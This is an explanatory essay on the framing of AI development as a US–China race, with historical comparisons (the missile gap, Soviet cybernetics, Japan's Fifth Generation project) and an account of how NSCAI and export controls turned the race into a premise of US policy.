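# How the idea of an AI race between nations shapes AI laboratories and policy

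## What the claim of an AI race says

Race framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between nations that one will win and the others will lose. Governments, companies and researchers have used it since about 2017, mostly about the United States and China, and it is now common in American arguments over AI regulation, chip exports and public spending. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 begins by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits.

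### The parts of the claim

People who say that two countries are racing make at least five claims: a rival wants the same thing, there is a finish line, the winner keeps the advantage, speed decides who wins, and restraint means losing. Each can be true while others are false. Two inventors seeking the same patent are rivals with a finish line and a prize that lasts for years. Two carmakers are also rivals and have good reason to hurry, but their competition has no finish line.

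"A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," writes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints. He thinks the stronger versions of the race story circulate almost only in the West. He does see companies, most of them American, competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. What China's leaders want is a separate factual dispute. The claim of a race must also specify what the countries are competing for, because which one is ahead depends on the measure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, holds that America is racing China. Its *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) credit the United States with 50 notable AI models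 in 2025 against China's 30, and with the higher-impact patents, but put China ahead in publications, citations, patent grants and the "AI of Things".

Accounts differ on whether an AI race has a finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) compare AI with the space race, which had an obvious end in planting a flag on the Moon. They see no such moment in AI, only a continuing build-up of capabilities. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international politics, instead describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two leading powers.

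The best candidate for a finish line is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a country might reach it suddenly through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further. They suspect that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is already an early stage of this. Arbel and Tokson answer that only exponential growth would turn such a loop into a durable lead, and that the known scaling laws are log-linear, so each equal gain in performance requires a multiple of the resources the last one did. They also expect chips and electricity to become the bottleneck. The dispute is unsettled, and the finish-line claim largely depends on it.

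A country that gets there first may not keep its advantage. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the release of o1, which showed that the approach worked at scale. That had been the main open question, and competitors then knew where to put their effort. If knowledge leaks this way, a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and hands-on know-how. How long a lead lasts may well depend on the layer of the technology, since competitors can copy an algorithm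 within months but need longer to build a chip industry.

The Action Plan makes a different, economic claim about lasting advantage when it promises that the largest ecosystem will set the standards. This depends on customers not switching to competitors. Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI (a product has them when it becomes more useful as more people use it) and see customers switching models based on cost and convenience, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

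The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that the hurry among people in AI doesn't show that speed decides the outcome. Many people can be building AI very fast, she points out, even if going very fast isn't each one's best selfish move. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify placing heavy burdens on everyone else and giving up on persuading the other players to slow down. Both justifications require the incentives to have the structure of a race.

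As a rough calculation, suppose hurrying raises a country's chance of arriving first by *p*, and arriving first rather than second is worth *V*. Suppose hurrying also adds *r* to the chance of a disaster that would do the country harm *L*. Hurrying is then in the country's self-interest only if *p* × *V* is greater than *r* × *L*. Without a finish line or a lasting advantage, *V* is modest, and leaks between laboratories reduce it further. Someone who expects superintelligence will put *V* very high, but has reason to put *r* and *L* high as well.

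The last claim, that restraint means losing, has the most influence in politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China in innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Whether a rule would lose the race depends on how long a delay it causes and how large the lead is. A two-week safety test would not use up a six-month lead, but a ban on training large models might. Someone can therefore accept every other part of the race claim and still favour a rule whose delay is shorter than the lead. Arbel and Tokson, who think an American lead is worth having, note that advanced economies regulate medicines, cars and toxic chemicals without assuming that doing so gives up their leadership in those industries.

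### Securitisation, the security dilemma and decisive advantage

The claim of an AI race is a frame, a description that emphasises some facts and leaves out others. How much it emphasises depends on the noun that follows "AI". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications, along with policy documents from government bodies and think tanks, and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. "AI race" and "AI competition" can cover rivalry of any kind. In their account, "arms race" and "cold war" add securitisation, in which a speaker presents the other state as a threat to national security grave enough to justify exceptional measures. "Cold war" also adds militarisation, since it describes relations in military terms and invites comparison with the US-Soviet contest. In practice the milder words can have the same effect,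 as in the first line of the Action Plan, which describes a "race" for "global dominance".

Part of the literature that He and Heeks reviewed defends securitisation on the grounds that AI has military as well as civilian uses, that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and that states and defence contractors are already spending heavily on AI. Critics say that Americans exaggerate Chinese capabilities and that technology companies profit from the exaggeration, though some of those critics grant that the belief is partly sincere. The charge of exaggeration is weaker than it was. A 2024 source in the review credited the United States with 61 notable machine-learning models and China with 15, while ITIF's figures for 2025 are 50 and 30. If the two counts use the same criteria, the gap has shrunk from four to one to less than two to one.

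There is more agreement about the phrase "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject it for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of an 'AI arms race'"), propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead, which drops the reference to weapons but still describes a race.

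The security dilemma is an older idea from the study of international relations. One state takes steps to protect itself, a second sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe, even if neither is aggressive. AI complicates this dilemma because a government cannot count a rival's AI as it counts planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different conclusions about who is stronger, which makes it easier for both to enter a war expecting to win.

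The claim of an AI race would be strongest if AI could confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly, because being second would then be intolerable. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination.

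But accepting the premise does not make racing wise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that might move the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. It concludes that racing would raise the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a state that puts survival first, and expects a rival to dominate it permanently, has a motive to strike before the rival finishes building superintelligence.

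### How a false story can do harm

Some of these dangers can arise without a real race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes between the dangers of race rhetoric alone, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper in late 2017, when the rhetoric was still fairly new.

Rhetoric alone can change what officials consider acceptable. Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-policy institute, warned that states acting as if they are in a race might ignore ethical rules when an advantage seems urgent enough, or follow them only to get ahead. He and Heeks found writers who blame cold-war language for discouraging joint research and for putting pressure on third countries to pick a side. They also report accusations of racial profiling in the China Initiative, a US programme of investigations into scientists. That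 programme is only loosely tied to talk about AI, since general fears about espionage could explain much of why it was created.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that an actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and governance and raises the risk of conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe one way it could raise that risk. Faster military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, which tempts governments, especially weaker ones, to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

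Winning an AI race has dangers beyond those of race rhetoric and the race itself. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might lose control of a superintelligence, in which case it would gain nothing from coming first.

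The division also explains how a story that starts out false can become true. Officials in one country come to believe in a race and speed up. Their counterparts abroad see the spending, and perhaps read the speeches, interpret both as hostile, and speed up as well. The first country then has evidence for its original belief. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays, raises the same worry. Computer Weekly's account of the essays, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, says the framing's power depends less on its accuracy than on its capacity to fulfil itself.

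This effect is plausible but largely unmeasured, and it is hard to separate the influence of the rhetoric from that of the events it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, as laboratories were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

### Counting the framing

*Mainframes*, published in August 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the best-known attempt to measure how common the race framing is. CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for a "competition frame", any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, and sorted the uses by purpose: motivating a change to the status quo, explaining how the world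 is, or critiquing the frame itself.

More articles used the race frame over time, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before most accounts of the AI race begin. Explanation was the most common purpose throughout, though motivation and critique became more frequent. In the United States, people from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense used the frame to motivate most often. Abroad, the French and Russian governments most often used it this way.

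CSET called these findings provisional, and they came from only three outlets, two of them for specialists. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) covered 7.9 million articles from 325 sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and 1,702 of those used the competition frame, more than used any of the study's three other frames: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Use of the competition frame again peaked in 2015, then declined and levelled off. In 2020 it occurred 728 times, in 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles.

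The search method partly explains why this share is so small when race talk seems to be everywhere. A program looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik", so it missed any article that told a race story in other terms. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six, or 2.4 per cent, that the search had missed, which they considered few. But all four frames together made up only 2.6 per cent of AI articles, so the total would nearly double if the same miss rate held generally.

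The count also does not distinguish between nations and companies, and about 30 per cent of the recorded uses come from press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire). It omits the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. The figures are therefore decent evidence that competition was the leading frame of the four in the American press, but they do not reliably show how often anyone described a race between the United States and China.

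Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for 2023 to 2026, when AI became widely discussed. The nearest large study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), used language models to extract the moral of 12,924 English-language news articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories drew lessons of caution more often than stories from the other regions, and lessons of innovation or collaboration less often. Most of that difference came from the generally more negative tone of North American news. These morals don't show how common the race frame is, because a cautionary story may or may not describe AI as a race. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 articles from three leading American newspapers into eight frames, but it covers only one year and so can't show a trend.

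The evidence on Congress consists of interpretations rather than counts. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) judged that the race with China was the dominant congressional concern about AI, whereas two years earlier the debate had been about fear and broad regulation. The titles of two Senate hearings, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in May 2023 and "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, fit that judgement.

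Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that House Republicans had invoked the race with China to support environmental waivers for mineral refineries, more coal production and energy for data centres. Democrats had also invoked it, often to attack the Trump administration. A new count would have to account for these different uses, which a keyword search would group together.

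## Earlier technology races and what became of them

Americans feared losing technology races long before anyone described AI as one. In the late 1950s they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A few years later some officials thought it would pull ahead through cybernetics, and in the 1980s many expected Japan to take over computing. Historians have since seen much of the record on all three, so they can compare what officials believed with what each rival was doing.

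### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union launched the first two Sputnik satellites in the following weeks. US intelligence agencies then judged, in a special intelligence estimate, that Soviet ICBM testing had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) dates the start of the "missile gap" controversy to that estimate.

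The best-known document of the scare, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), grew out of a civil defence study of fallout shelters. The National Security Council authorised the study in April 1957, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Security Resources Panel (1957), usually known as the Gaither committee after its first chairman, went well beyond shelters. It told President Eisenhower that November that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". It mainly feared that a surprise attack could destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground, and warned that by 1959 they might be "almost completely vulnerable" under existing programmes. It advised raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and the force of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240.

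The report was secret, but its contents soon reached the press. According to a newspaper article in the CIA's files, Eisenhower maintained that it mattered no more than other advisory studies. But Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) later ranked it among the few documents that had most shaped American strategic thinking. Soon afterwards, a speaker at a congressional hearing said that it had "invented the first missile gap". That overstates the panel's role, since it took its figures on Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies.

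Those agencies revised their figures several times. The numbers below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal study that the analyst Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, and from the estimate that ended the controversy, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the Office of the Historian has published. The last row comes from Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

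| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence agencies jointly | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10 to 25 launchers at that date |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
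| In retrospect | Day | 4 missiles |

The first figure was what the Soviet Union could have, and the second was what the agencies thought it probably would have. If Day's count is right, the second was at least 35 times the real number, and even the corrected estimate of September 1961 was more than double it.

The analysts could monitor the Soviet missile's test flights, so they had good evidence that it worked, but almost none on how many the factories were making or where the army was putting them. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates at the CIA, admitted in a draft briefing in February 1961 that he would rather have given no numbers at all. He felt he had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer. The analysts therefore reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and how much they thought its leaders valued missiles, and projected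 a large, steady build-up. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. This was sensible, since most of the country had not been photographed, but it meant that very little could prove the estimate wrong.

The Air Force took this reasoning furthest. Day writes that its analysts insisted there might be many Soviet missiles wherever American spy planes had not yet flown, and that the United States therefore needed many of its own. In the September 1961 estimate, the head of Air Force intelligence gave the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one of his reasons for believing it had a bigger force. The Army, which had less to gain from a large missile programme, often dissented in favour of lower numbers.

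In 1961, US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and awkward to handle, and to develop a smaller successor. Soviet leaders had meanwhile built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The agencies' estimates of that force had been roughly correct. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the overestimate of the ICBM force by boasting of a strength the country did not have.

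In the 1960 election campaign John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Day shows that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, partly on Soviet missiles, although a popular story holds that Kennedy didn't know better until he took office. When Kennedy asked how the United States itself stood in the "missile race", Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The briefing doesn't prove that Kennedy lied, because the first successful spy satellite, Corona, flew only the following month, and the Air Force was still arguing for the worst case. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was a comparison between the missiles the United States planned to build and forecasts of those the Soviet Union would build.

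Satellite photographs disproved the belief. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopaedia, the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, reviewed Corona pictures in January 1961 and said in February that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet build-up. The agencies did not cut their estimate until September. According to Day, definitive proof came from a satellite mission late that year, by which time the belief had lasted about four years.

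American missile programmes continued. The Pentagon's plan for the fiscal years 1967 to 1971, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, kept the Minuteman ICBM at "the previously approved level of 1,000 missiles" and budgeted $2.9 billion for replacing the first model with newer ones. It is hard to say how much of that force was due to the false estimates, because in 1961 the agencies also expected Soviet numbers to climb once the smaller missile was ready.

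### Soviet cybernetics

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press of the early 1950s denounced it as a reactionary pseudoscience. After Stalin's death it became fashionable, and by 1961 Soviet enthusiasts were proposing to link the country's computer centres into one network to plan the whole economy. The Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

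The historian Slava Gerovitch describes what followed in Washington in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay in *Baltic Worlds*. The CIA set up a special branch to study the Soviet programme, and its analysts warned that computer-run factories could raise Soviet productivity enough to disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962, John Ford, who led this work, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at McNamara's house when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba broke up the meeting. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, and that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have factories run by self-teaching computers.

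President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work, and Wiesner assembled a panel of leading scientists. Kenneth Arrow, an economist on the panel, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations already did. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also took part, recalled that the panel had reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". He added that the opposite finding would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years.

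According to Gerovitch, the CIA had mistaken the hopes of Soviet cyberneticians for the policy of their government. When Wiesner went to see Soviet automation in 1964, the only modern automated plant he could find bottled champagne. Officials in Moscow disliked the plan for a computer network because computerised decisions threatened their power, and they delayed it with reviews and reorganisations until it was abandoned. The institute that was supposed to design the network, founded in 1963, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. The only network it built connected two computers. When its economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share a military network, the ministry refused because it feared losing its own funding if it cooperated.

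The panel's verdict had little effect on the people who had raised the alarm. The panel stopped work after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, and the CIA went on reporting the danger. In 1966 the agency counted 350 Soviet computer centres that "might become nodes" in a national network. The following year an Air Force colonel warned that the Soviet Union might one day impose its system on America from a computerised command centre. No single discovery ended the scare, but by the end of the 1960s cybernetics had become, even in the Soviet Union, what the publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* calls a "shallow fashionable trend".

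The scare's effect on American spending is less clear. From 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid generously for AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, and in the late 1960s it began the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Gerovitch points out that J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office responsible, was close to Wiesner and to members of the panel, and he argues that the scare turned science administrators' attention towards computers and their users. The evidence for this link is personal connections and timing, and Licklider had his own reasons for wanting interactive computers, which he had published in 1960.

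### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981 (David Warren, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, 1982), and its trade ministry began funding it in 1982. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer for the 1990s that would serve as a base for AI, with many processors working in parallel and programs written as statements in logic. In 1983, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American readership with *The Fifth Generation*, whose subtitle included the phrase "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World". They argued that Japan could dominate computing through machines that reason from stored knowledge, and they called for a national response.

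By then, DARPA's Strategic Computing program was under way. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs its history from interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, but they saw far more than other outsiders have.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that American computer research had lacked money since the mid-1970s and was ready for rapid progress. He suggested a large new programme in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its own. In a September 1982 proposal, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and cited competition with Japan as the justification. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI, and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership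 in the computer field". Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was just as alarmed and wrote to the heads of computer companies.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Japan mainly wanted machines to translate its language and had chosen an unpromising technical path. Roland and Shiman report that he nonetheless saw in the Japanese project "a potent political lever" for getting new money. Congressional contacts advised him that a request of this size would need a clear, hard-hitting case, so he pressed Kahn to add military products to a plan that had been mostly about basic research. The programme that began in 1983 promised a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

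Japan was only one of the reasons for Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman also cite the Reagan administration's military build-up, the success of "smart" weapons in the Falklands War, and advances in chips and computer design. But Kahn based his written request for the money on the Japanese project. An American paper from the programme's early days, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) has put online, remarked that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to advanced computing. *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, an online history, credits Japan's announcement with prompting Britain's Alvey Programme and the European ESPRIT programme. American companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which spent $300 million over eight years.

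According to its accounts, DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing over eleven fiscal years. The programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though a related line of robotic vans continued at Carnegie Mellon University. The largest disappointments were computer vision and general-purpose "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Work on speech recognition and processing ordinary language met or beat its targets, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. Supporters said that a scheduling program for military transport repaid all the money spent on AI through its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War. The programme had left out computer networks until late in the decade. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Jonathan Bowen observes that Tim Berners-Lee developed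 the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding.

Japan's Fifth Generation project missed its goals too. Roland and Shiman write that it improved the country's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They credit that lead to many companies and programmes. They add that some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan was already heading the wrong way before the United States reacted. The Japanese project might have failed just as completely if Congress had spent nothing.

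### What corrected each belief

In each case Americans judged a rival's capabilities by its publicity. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles, Soviet scientists promoted a network their government didn't want, and Japan announced goals that nobody knew how to reach. Some of the Americans who repeated these claims stood to gain from them, but the evidence about their motives is mixed. Cooper used an argument he did not fully believe, Kent and his colleagues seem to have been honestly mistaken, and Simon's panel turned down a chance to enrich its own field.

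Belief in the missile gap ended soonest and most completely because it concerned objects that cameras could find. Specialists dismissed the cybernetics threat within about a year of Schlesinger's memo, but they had only their own judgement to set against that of others, and CIA analysts could ignore it. The claim about Japan took ten years to correct because it concerned what a research project would eventually produce, and people had to wait for the project to finish.

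These corrections did little to reverse what the alarm had helped to start. The government created both DARPA and NASA in response to Sputnik, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and both outlasted the fear of Soviet missiles by decades. When Strategic Computing fell short, DARPA dropped the goal of machine intelligence and moved the effort into a new programme called high performance computing. Roland and Shiman found that Congress never asked for an account of the old one. The spending still produced some good research. DARPA later funded the ARPANET, and the parallel computers that Strategic Computing supported proved useful after the Japanese threat had faded. These results don't make a false alarm a sound way to choose what to fund.

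### Where the comparison with AI fails

James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to comparing AI with any earlier arms race because nobody can count AI the way governments counted battleships, missiles or bombs. The missile gap only partly supports his argument. For the first three years of that dispute, nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles either, and people argued from assumptions, much as they do about AI now.

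Different evidence can settle such a dispute about AI. Missile sites took about two years to build, according to the September 1961 estimate, so photographs of sites under construction also gave a fair idea of the force two years later. Satellites can photograph AI data centres too, but a building's size doesn't reveal how capable the models inside it are. However, anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, which no American could do with a Soviet missile. Outside tests can correct mistaken beliefs about released models fairly quickly, but they help much less with unreleased models or with what a government intends to do next.

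Lewis also stresses that dozens of private companies, guided by profit, drive competition in AI. In 1982 the situation was nearly the reverse. Cooper toured the computer industry looking for support and came back complaining that companies had no vision, though Roland and Shiman think many didn't want to work with the government. Because public money paid for Strategic Computing, DARPA could wind it down when it disappointed. If American officials decided that they had overestimated China, American AI companies would still compete for customers and have much the same reasons to spend.

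These three cases also can't show that present fears about China are false, because they were all chosen from alarms that turned out to be exaggerated. Other alarms were justified. The Gaither panel pointed out that the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1946 and by 1957 had made enough nuclear material for at least 1,500 weapons. When Kahn warned in 1982 that Japan might overtake the United States in AI, he could point to memory chips, in which Japan had already overtaken the United States within a decade.

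## How official documents and their authors made the race a premise of US policy

A claim becomes a premise of policy once officials build on it without defending it again. In Washington, this usually takes several steps. Congress or the president sets up a body whose mandate already assumes the claim. The body writes a report, and lawmakers and departments turn some of its recommendations into laws, budget lines and regulations. Some of the report's contributors then take the government posts that carry it out. Later reports start from the new policy and propose the next step. The claim that the US is in an AI race with China went through this process between 2018 and 2022, and parts of the process have been repeated since.

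### China's plan and the American commission

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a journalist's history of the race framing, reports that American technology and defence circles reacted at once. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They compared the contest to the space race and thought it might matter more.

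Americans have repeated the 2030 target ever since. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on China's AI ambitions. The wording varies. "A world leader" allows for other leaders, but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) opens by stating that China wants to become "the global leader", which implies there can be only one. The target is real and public, but Lin objects to the picture of a single state-directed effort that Americans built around it, because he finds that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the government does.

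In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In a letter introducing the NSCAI's final report, its executive director describes the mission Congress gave it as "to maintain the United States' advantage" in AI. A commission with that mission will study how large the advantage is and how to keep it. It has much less reason to ask whether China is competing for the same thing, or whether keeping the advantage should come before other aims.

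Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired NSCAI. Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry. According to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), they included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. Federal departments lent it civilian and military staff. Members of Congress and their aides also worked closely with it, in the executive director's words, "to accelerate our government's adoption of AI for national security purposes". Many of the people who would later decide on its recommendations therefore knew about them long before the report came out in March 2021.

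NSCAI warned in the report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. It also wanted $40 billion to expand AI research, which it called a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs". According to VentureBeat, the commission expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

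The report was more moderate about trade than this list suggests. Klein, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, quoted its statement that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". The Biden administration largely followed this approach. Its controls on China were severe but covered a narrow range of products.

### From recommendations to law

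After NSCAI delivered its report, its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said that the commission's members would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next National Defense Authorization Act, as Defense Daily reported. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes this act, which sets defence policy every year, as one of the few bills that Congress must pass. The fiscal year 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many of them speed up the military's use of AI, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and policies for it. A legislator who doubts that there is an AI race rarely gets to vote on that question alone, because the provisions are part of a bill that also pays for soldiers and ships.

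Some recommendations come from legislators themselves. In 2020, the House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force called for an AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A later report (Future of Defense Task Force, 2023) tracked the task force's 14 recommendations and their 55 parts through defence laws, spending bills and executive orders.

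It is harder to say how much of NSCAI's advice the government took. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* credits the commission with recommendations in "over 190 laws" in 2021, but Congress passed fewer laws than that that year, so the figure must count something else. For comparison, FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, reports that commissions that Congress created for reasons other than a disaster have had about 31 per cent of their recommendations adopted in full. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which also had close ties to Congress, was doing better, with 25 of its 52 legislative proposals about to pass in a single defence act.

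The budget figures suggest that NSCAI partly succeeded. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is a little more than double but well short of the fivefold rise the commission wanted. The commission came closer to its goal on chip factories. It asked for a large tax credit for semiconductor manufacturers, and in August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with a 25 per cent credit and about $52 billion for the industry. But a global chip shortage was forcing carmakers to idle factories at the time, so Congress also had reasons to act that had nothing to do with AI.

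### The export controls of October 2022

The advice on chips from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) went furthest. The commission wanted the United States to "stay at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microelectronics, where each generation packs more computing power into the same area. Robert Work, who led the commission alongside Schmidt, thought the country had such a lead but could easily lose it. WestExec quotes him as saying "we're 110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind", referring to the distance between China and Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced hardware.

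The commission's plan relied on "choke points", the few places in the supply chain that a buyer cannot avoid. Only a handful of companies make the most important chipmaking tools: Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Nikon and Canon in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. NSCAI proposed that the three governments adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for exports of advanced tools to China, under which officials would refuse a licence unless the exporter gave a good reason. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, adds that NSCAI wanted to turn a "longstanding regulatory practice" into formal policy. American regulators had already been trying to keep China's chip industry two generations behind, and NSCAI cited AI as the reason to formalise the practice.

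In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, researchers connected with the Georgetown research centre CSET, had published a Brookings paper on the same idea, keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the two-generation target. He told a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, it had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Schmidt had founded the project to continue NSCAI's work, with Bajraktari in charge.

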